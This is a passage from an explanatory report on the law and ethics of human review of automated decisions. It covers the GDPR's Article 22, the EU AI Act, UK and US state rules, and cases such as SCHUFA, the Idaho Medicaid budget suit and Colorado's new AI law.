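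Imperfect review can still help people if the institution would have used the software anyway. In Texas, physicians at Cohere approved many of the Medicare requests that its software had not, and many of those patients would have been worse off if the software had made the final decision. The experiments show that reviewers miss many errors, not that they miss all of them. But if the promise of human review persuaded a regulator to allow the software, the right comparison is with the older process that the software replaced.

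A better reply to Green is that a promise of human review gives people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna still have a case largely because their plans and California law say that a doctor must decide. Without that requirement, Cigna could have let its PxDx software issue the refusals, and the patients would have had a much weaker case. Green could fairly answer that PxDx had been running for over a decade before reporters exposed it, and that the lawsuit is in its fourth year.

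Testing reviewers as he proposes also takes time and money, and a small agency might keep a slow or inconsistent manual process because it can't afford to gather the evidence needed to replace it. Even so, his central demand seems right. An institution that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

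If human reviewers are this unreliable, a person who has received an unfavorable decision from a machine might benefit more from a better machine than from human review. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes a version of this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individualized, and that automation harms others in society. He concludes that none supports a general right.

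Huq compares machines with actual officials, who can also be biased and may be unable to give the real reasons for their decisions. An auditor can run a model on thousands of cases to look for a pattern of mistakes, which is much harder to do with a caseworker. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, and thinks this would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better.

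Calibration alone doesn't help a person whose claim was wrongly refused. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 claims, gives each refusal a 90% chance of being correct, and is right about 900 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it has wrongly refused 100 people, each of whom may have a document that would prove the error. A court could review the model's calibration, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and leave all 100 refusals in place.

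### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also law professors, argue that people affected by significant AI decisions should be able to contest them, both to correct errors and to respect their dignity. They draw on procedures that private companies already run, such as disputes over credit-card charges and copyright takedowns. The law can set out the steps of such a procedure in detail or leave them to the company, and it can also specify what counts as a good reason to reverse a decision.

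These choices matter because the company hearing the complaint is often the one that made the decision. Lyons and colleagues quote Kaminski, who doubted in an earlier article whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process and fair results. If the duty to hear complaints were vague, Cigna could meet it by having a second doctor repeat the first refusal. Van Terheyden won because he could go to someone outside the company.

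Contesting a decision is also different from learning how to get a better one next time. Lyons and colleagues describe software that gives a rejected person a list of changes that would reverse the outcome, such as a higher income. That advice is useful if the decision was correct, but a person whose income was recorded wrongly needs someone to correct the record.

Huq disagrees with Kaminski and Urban less than it seems. A right to contest a decision doesn't determine who must hear the challenge, and software could decide some challenges well, particularly those about a missing invoice or a wrong date. Huq's audits would find faults that affect many people, while individual challenges would bring in facts that were never in the data. They disagree more sharply about people who have no new facts but still want a human to hear them.

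### Being heard by someone answerable

One argument for giving these people a human reviewer is that an institution owes them more than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the European AI Act, treats accountability, empathy and the absence of bias as parts of fairness. A human reviewer can be asked to justify a decision and can lose their job over it. They can also recognise what a refusal means to someone who is about to lose their home, and decide to look at the case again.

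The argument that human reviewers are answerable for their decisions has less force when the reviewer is anonymous and has a target of four minutes per case. The patient never meets her, and the insurer pays if her decision is wrong. An institution can also use software and still be answerable, provided a named official has to defend its decisions. But without a human reviewer, people lose the chance to persuade someone that the rule itself is wrong or doesn't fit their case. Software that applied Robodebt's income averaging perfectly would have upheld every debt the method produced. The department's own staff also upheld those debts, and it was members of an outside tribunal who rejected the method.

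People tend to prefer human reviewers. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Respondents preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity, being properly understood and a better chance of winning. If people prefer human reviewers partly because they expect to win more often, some of that preference might disappear once they saw how often human reviewers uphold refusals.

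Offering an appeal doesn't always make a decision seem fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020) and found that none improved users' sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control compared with having no appeal. Many users objected to the platform's rules or to automated moderation itself, which an appeal over one post couldn't address. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues valued human re-review highly, but they had not just lost a case. Neither study shows how people feel after a real appeal with something serious at stake.

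### When software is more accurate than the staff

A right to human review is hardest to justify when the software makes fewer mistakes than the people available. Suppose an AI reviewer decides 95% of appeals correctly and the staff decide 85% correctly. Sending 1,000 appeals to the staff instead of the software would produce 150 wrong decisions rather than 50, and would probably take longer.

Having staff check the software's decisions could also increase the number of mistakes. If they correct 20 of its 50 mistakes but wrongly change 60 of its 950 correct decisions, the total rises from 50 mistakes to 90. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than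 the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is likely to be more accurate than staff at a growing number of institutions.

An institution could reduce the harm from reviewers' mistakes by letting them reverse the software's refusals but not its approvals. Their mistakes would then mostly cost the institution money. This suits an insurer or a benefit agency better than an employer with one vacancy, because there accepting one applicant means turning away another.

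Institutions should be careful about claiming that their software is more accurate than their staff. The usual test measures only how often the two agree. If the staff are right 85% of the time, software that always agrees with them is also right 85% of the time. Amazon's system agreed almost perfectly with human reviewers on sellers' appeals, but that can't show that it was better than the reviewers. To establish that, an institution would need experts to examine a sample of appeals with all the evidence and without seeing what the software or the staff decided.

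Even if the software passes such a test, it will do badly on appeals that depend on evidence it can't obtain or on an objection to the rule it applies. For most other appeals, it would be reasonable to let the software review them first, as long as anyone who loses can still get a human review. American disability claimants, for example, wait months for a hearing. If accurate software could approve some of their claims within a day, those claimants would be paid months earlier, and everyone else could keep their place in the queue for a judge.

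## European and British law on human intervention

For many automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires something close to a process in which software decides first and a person reviews the decision on request. But Article 22 applies only to decisions, and a gatekeeping system may just rank applications, close appeals or answer the phone. An institution can therefore argue that its system makes no decisions, and courts have begun to rule on when that argument fails.

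### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and its effect must be serious enough.

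The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. It relied partly on the law's preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, such as when an agency stops their benefits. The "similarly significant" test is vaguer. A ban from Instagram would probably meet it for someone who runs a business there, but perhaps not for someone who hasn't posted in years.

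A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court called this a prohibition in principle, which means that it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. This matters because many people don't know that software refused them.

Automated decision-making must be more than useful to count as "necessary", but a high volume of cases can help meet that test. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 200 applications would find it harder to show that need.

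An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the Court held that these include at least the same three rights. A government therefore can't authorise automated benefit decisions without giving claimants a way to reach a person. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, which many insurers and benefit agencies use.

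These rights only take effect after the decision, and only if the person asks. The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to act on such a request, and longer for complex ones. That may be soon enough for someone refused a loan, but it is too long for a patient who has to leave a rehabilitation centre within days.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

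The CJEU rejected that defence. If a bank "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role, so SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to produce it lawfully.

The Court was also worried that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judgment partly closes the loophole for early automated stages that Binns and Veale had pointed out two years earlier.

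The scope of the ruling is disputed. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding about what banks do with low scores. Another bank might overrule its scores often enough to change the result. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, also treats the meaning of "draws strongly" as an open question. The ruling clearly covers a bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, but it is uncertain whether it covers one that refuses 70%.

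I expect the ruling to cover software an organisation uses on its own cases too, though this is also an inference. SCHUFA involved a separate company, and the gap that worried the Court is smaller when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" came first in its reasoning and didn't depend on there being two companies.

### When human involvement is only symbolic

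An organisation can also argue that a person made the decision, but under the 2018 guidelines that person's oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested such a claim in April 2023, in one of several cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber's software had flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

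The judgment doesn't bind courts outside the Netherlands, but its approach to proof is useful to anyone challenging an AI gatekeeper. A driver can't know what happened inside Uber's risk team. If the company has to show what its reviewers looked at and could change, a statement that a human was involved won't be enough. Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, would have struggled to pass this test.

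### Applying the law to three gates

Suppose the recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications works for a German employer. Under settled law, a score can be a decision, and the GDPR's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making. The CJEU has not ruled on whether a ranking like this one is a decision about each of the other 950 applicants, but the inference that it is seems strong. The employer could reply that a human chose where to stop reading, but that choice was about the recruiter's own time and involved no judgment of any individual applicant. The inference would be weaker if she often read further down the list or searched the rest for people the software had missed.

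If the ranking does count, the employer needs an exception and must let rejected applicants ask for a person to review their applications. The extra work could be manageable. If 5% of the 950 asked, the recruiter would have about 48 more applications to read, roughly doubling her work on that vacancy.

If software made the original refusal, and the refusal was serious enough for Article 22, the person has a right under that article to human intervention where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. Having software close the appeal doesn't satisfy that right, because it is only a second automated check.

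If a caseworker made the original refusal, the legal position is much less certain. The person refused could argue that closing the appeal is a new decision, because it removes the last chance of changing the outcome inside the institution. The institution could answer that the refusal caused the harm and that closing the appeal left the person no worse off. The first argument is stronger when closure makes the refusal of a benefit final, but it is still an inference. The question matters less on large platforms, because the Digital Services Act separately forbids them from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

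The third gate is a chatbot that never offers to connect a customer to staff. Article 22 gives her no general right to speak to an employee, but she can demand human intervention if software has made a significant decision about her. The GDPR requires organisations to make that right easy to use, so a chatbot that ignores her request would put the company in breach. If an employee made the decision, or nobody has made one yet, Article 22 probably doesn't help her, and she would need a law that deals with customer service directly.

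### The right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what to argue against. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to such decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation". The main purpose of this right is to let them give their point of view and contest the result. The organisation must explain, briefly and in plain language, which of their personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

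The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if her income had been €300 a month higher. That may not reveal that her income was recorded wrongly, but the Court noted that she has a separate right to see the data and check them.

A company can't defeat the right simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This puts the customer in a considerably better position than the Houston teachers, whose employer's supplier kept its scoring method secret.

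### The AI Act's rules on oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act instead provides for human involvement by regulating how systems are designed. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and in deciding eligibility for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

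This is a sensible list, but experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how unevenly the law divides responsibility for the bias between the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but the employer or agency decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour. Article 14 also gives the affected person no right to reach the overseer.

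Article 86 does give that person a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask an organisation what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a score. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to hear the challenge.

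Neither article helps much yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. For the uses described here, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention Article 86. A person could try to use it now, but the organisation would have a reasonable argument for refusing.

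Under the amended law, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged ranking tool from 2026 without having to comply. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, which limits the exemption, though people will disagree about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

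### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 itself, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would have made it much easier for the employer with 200 applications to justify automated screening.

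EU governments seem to have resisted the Commission's proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 20, 2026) revised the Commission's proposal, and according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), the emerging compromise appeared to drop those changes. That text was a negotiating draft, and both the Council and the European Parliament must agree before any change becomes law. The July 2026 regulation that delayed the AI Act's rules did not amend Article 22.

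### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively, so the old rules still matter for earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For decisions using other data, an organisation no longer has to meet one of the three old exceptions, but it still needs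 a lawful basis for using the data.

In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers adjust parts of the scheme by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. The new approach makes it easier for a British employer to rank 1,000 applications automatically, because the employer no longer has to show that automation is necessary. But the protection depends more on applicants using their rights, and the low appeal rates in American health insurance suggest that many won't.

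The ICO began consulting on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on March 31. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning that includes "a conclusion or outcome". That could cover some scores and rankings, as the SCHUFA ruling does in the EU. British courts can take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU.

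For human involvement to count, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers. A company therefore can't call a rejection a human decision merely because an employee would look at it if the applicant complained. The complaint route is one of the safeguards for an automated decision.

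Organisations evidently find meaningful human involvement hard to implement. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that they implement it inconsistently. Clearer guidance should help those that want to comply, but a job applicant still can't see whether a recruiter opened her file.

### Rights to reach a person

Some newer consumer laws give people a right to human contact whether or not software has made a decision about them. EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services contracts made at a distance, has applied since June 19, 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, a consumer can get human intervention on request before signing. After the contract begins, the right continues only "in justified cases".

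Suppose a woman applies for a loan online and the chatbot keeps misunderstanding her question about early repayment. She can insist on speaking to a person, who must use the same language as the pre-contract information she received. Article 22 would not help her, because nobody has refused her anything. But the directive is mainly about explaining the product, so the employee doesn't need the power to approve her loan. Some more specific EU laws on particular financial products also take precedence over the directive.

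Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, applies beyond finance to suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telecoms, and to large companies in other sectors. Companies may not make an answering machine or similar automated system the only way to get help, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. Companies must answer, on average, 95% of those requests within three minutes. The 12-month period for adapting to the law ends in late December 2026.

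This law comes closest to solving the problem of chatbots that never offer to transfer customers to staff. The three-minute target also makes it harder for a company to promise callers a human and then leave them waiting for an hour. But the person who answers may be unable to reverse a refusal. The law generally gives companies 15 working days to decide a complaint, so a customer disputing a bill could speak to someone within three minutes and still have to wait for a decision.

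## American law on hearings, appeals and human review

The United States has no national counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. People refused by a public agency can rely on the Constitution, but people refused by a company depend mostly on state and local laws. The broadest of these laws don't apply until January 2027.

The Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This rule generally doesn't bind private companies. Meta can close an account, and a private employer can ignore an application, without owing anyone a constitutional hearing.

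### Goldberg and Mathews

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while they wait. The agency must tell recipients its reasons in good time and let them speak in person and question the witnesses against them. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence from the hearing.

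Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop George Eldridge's Social Security disability benefits before holding a hearing. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and that officials can decide most of these cases from written medical reports. Eldridge could recover the missed payments if he won, but a final decision typically took more than a year.

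Courts still use the test from *Mathews* to decide how much procedure a person is due. They weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court was wary of using overturn rates as evidence for the second factor. The two sides in *Mathews* proposed rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. The Court said that such statistics rarely measure fairness well.

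### Screening requests for a hearing

Suppose a state agency cuts people's benefits and 10,000 of them ask for a hearing. Software passes 6,000 requests to hearing officers and closes the other 4,000 as hopeless. If the benefit is need-based welfare, closing those requests is almost certainly unlawful under *Goldberg*. For other benefits, a court would probably apply the *Mathews* test.

The first factor would depend on how much money people lose and how long they go without it. The second would depend on how many of the 4,000 would have won. If 5% would have won, the software wrongly closed 200 requests. An employee who spent 15 minutes reading each closed request would need 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $50,000, or $250 for each wrongful closure if the employee catches them all. Many people would lose more than that in a month without benefits, so the agency would probably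 have to pay for the extra check.

If only four of the 4,000 would have won, finding each one would cost $12,500, and the agency would have a much better argument. But it could make that argument only if it had checked enough closed requests to know how many would have won.

Software that only delays hearings would be harder to challenge. *Mathews* requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", but the Court accepted a wait of more than a year in that case. The test also doesn't clearly guarantee a human decision-maker. An agency could argue that its software is more accurate than its hearing officers, so a human would add little under the second factor. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software could replace the impartial official *Goldberg* requires.

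### Idaho's home-care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs on a form, and software uses the form to calculate a budget. For one woman in 2011–12, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made other adjustments.

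People whose budgets had fallen sued the state in 2012. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of benefits, violating due process. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records to build the tool, but could use only 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10–15% of participants too little money, but never checked the actual number.

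Idaho once let participants ask a person to reconsider the budget the software had set. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, which suggests that they were useful, but the state then abolished that step. The 62% covers only reconsidered budgets, so it doesn't contradict the lower estimate for all participants.

The remaining appeal system was a poor substitute. One of two program managers first reviewed the file and could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", which no rule defined. If she refused, she gave no reasons. The participant could later go to a hearing officer, who had no power to change the budget. Some 859 participants had no guardian and didn't live with a close relative, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. When a lawyer asked how the state ensured that these people's appeals were filed, a program manager answered, "I’m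 not aware that we do anything."

The state also barred participants from using the assessment booklet as evidence at hearings, because its publisher feared losing sales if people copied it. A few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's concern, which a court order limiting access to the booklet could largely address.

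Winmill ordered the state to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the software and test it regularly, but he did not ban it. The state also had to define "health and safety", explain refusals and let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet on appeal. Before confirming any cut, it had to make sure a competent person had committed to helping the participant. He expected clear standards to make hearings quicker, and the savings to offset some of the cost of writing the standards.

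Idaho had argued that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that hundreds of people could still have too little.

Winning in court did not quickly produce a better system. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* reports that an earlier injunction restored more than that amount. The parties later agreed that Idaho would develop a replacement system. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The delay is real, but the ACLU of Idaho represents the participants, and the state might dispute the word "fair".

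The state also considered another assessment tool whose publisher wouldn't let Medicaid recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic".

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. A federal court had already temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The replacement drops many of the original duties, including impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

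Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. If software materially influences a refusal in a covered field, such as employment or housing, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask the organisation to correct incorrect data and to provide "meaningful human review", which it must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

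The law defines this review well. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the relevant evidence available and not default to the software's output. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files would not meet this standard. But the law mostly exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and separately exempts insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms. HIPAA also covers Medicaid programs, so the Colorado law may not apply to a home-care budget like Idaho's, even though it lists public benefits as a covered field.

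The law also excludes content moderation, which leaves out most of the disputes with Meta. It excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology too, so an agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS could argue that the system is exempt. Customer-service triage and administrative routing fall outside the law only if they don't materially influence access to a covered service, so software that closed requests for human review would be hard to defend as routing.

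The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published a draft that lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, the cost and the organisation's size. Under the draft, the organisation would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. A review would be presumed reasonable if the refusal severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need.

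In one of the draft's examples, software predicts that a tenant won't pay her rent, and the landlord declines to renew her lease. The software counted lease violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Running it again wouldn't help because it would still lack the investigation's findings, so the reviewer has to look at her evidence.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix it before he takes action. A tenant whose landlord ignored her request could complain to the attorney general but couldn't sue under this law.

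### California and New York City

California's regulations also start to apply on January 1, 2027. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* lists section 7221 among them. That section lets people opt out of automated decisions on important matters unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the California rules apply only if software replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft was broader. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the opt-out should cover only decisions made without human involvement, and the final rules adopt that limit.

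New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before use, and publish a summary of the audit. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

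| | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size doing business in the state, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data | Employers and employment agencies |
| Trigger | Software materially influences a refusal in employment, education, housing, finance, health care, insurance or essential public services | Software makes an important decision without human involvement in the first five of those fields | Software substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion |
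| Must a human hear an appeal? | Yes, on request, if commercially reasonable | Only if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | No |
| Notable exceptions | Content moderation, fraud prevention, many insurers and health organisations | Some tools that only assess ability to do a job or course | Tools with a minor role in the decision |

If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications, Colorado's law probably covers the other 950 applicants, because it expressly includes software that affects selection by ranking people. In California, the employer would struggle to show human involvement, because nobody has analysed those 950 applications. The state's exception for hiring tools could still free the employer from having to offer either an opt-out or an appeal, provided the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.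 In New York City, applicants could read the audit, but it wouldn't reveal the kind of age bias that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, calls the California appeal "a loophole for companies, not a right for customers" because businesses can use it to avoid offering an opt-out. But the appeal may be more useful than the opt-out to someone whom software has wrongly refused, because few people know in advance that the software will misjudge them.

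### Industry's objections

In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of Colorado's August draft were unworkable. A small firm may not have a second qualified person who is independent of the first decision-maker. The draft allows for this by requiring independence only "whenever feasible", and a firm's size is also a factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable.

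The Chamber has a stronger case against the draft's ban on using automated decision software to assist the reviewer. It says the ban would make reviews slow and costly for companies that issue thousands of refusals. Experiments on automation bias justify not showing the reviewer a second recommendation, but software that finds the right page in a 300-page file could help her reach her own view. A ban limited to scores and recommendations would protect her judgment at less cost.

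The draft would also require organisations to suspend a refusal, where possible, during a review, which could take 45 days. Crenshaw warns that this could delay hiring, and that repeated requests to correct data could keep a case open indefinitely. Limiting repeat requests that offer no new evidence seems fair. Abolishing the suspension would be harsher on people such as the tenant, who might lose her home before anyone read her evidence.

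The attorney general revised the draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber welcomed some changes but objected to a presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. A careful reviewer who agreed with accurate software would trigger the presumption, but the employer can rebut it with evidence of independent review, much as the Amsterdam court expected of Uber.

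The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost. Its concerns are reasonable, especially since the rules might not be final until shortly before they take effect. The attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise isn't binding.

The staff time needed for human review depends heavily on how many people ask for it. If software helps an employer reject 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of them request a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours a year. At the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, they would take 575 hours. Most employers of that size can afford to pay for that staff time, though reviewing a complicated loan or tenancy decision would take longer.

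EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked Colorado for stronger rules at the time of the October hearing.

### Reaching a person in customer service

Laws about important decisions don't help much when a chatbot doesn't transfer a customer to a person. After hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125, the company's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, Elliott reports. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer. If software had refused her a refund, she might have argued in Colorado that the refusal was a decision about a financial service, but it isn't clear that a chatbot has decided anything when it leaves her waiting for an employee.

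In August 2024 the Biden administration said the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing one button. The bureau never proposed the rule. In 2025 two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would let callers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States.

California's AB 578, passed in 2025, requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when automated support can't solve their problem. Neither measure goes as far as Spain's three-minute target.

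### Federal efforts to displace state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's rewrite was probably in part a response to this pressure, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). xAI has also sued over Colorado's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new version's start.

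An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress has to override the state law. Congress considered doing so in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Businesses have a reasonable argument for one national standard, since an employer hiring in Denver, Los Angeles and New York has to follow three sets of rules. The effect on applicants would depend on whether Congress replaced the state rights or only removed them. Participants in Idaho's Medicaid program would keep their protection either way, because it comes from the Constitution.

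## Deciding which cases to send to a person

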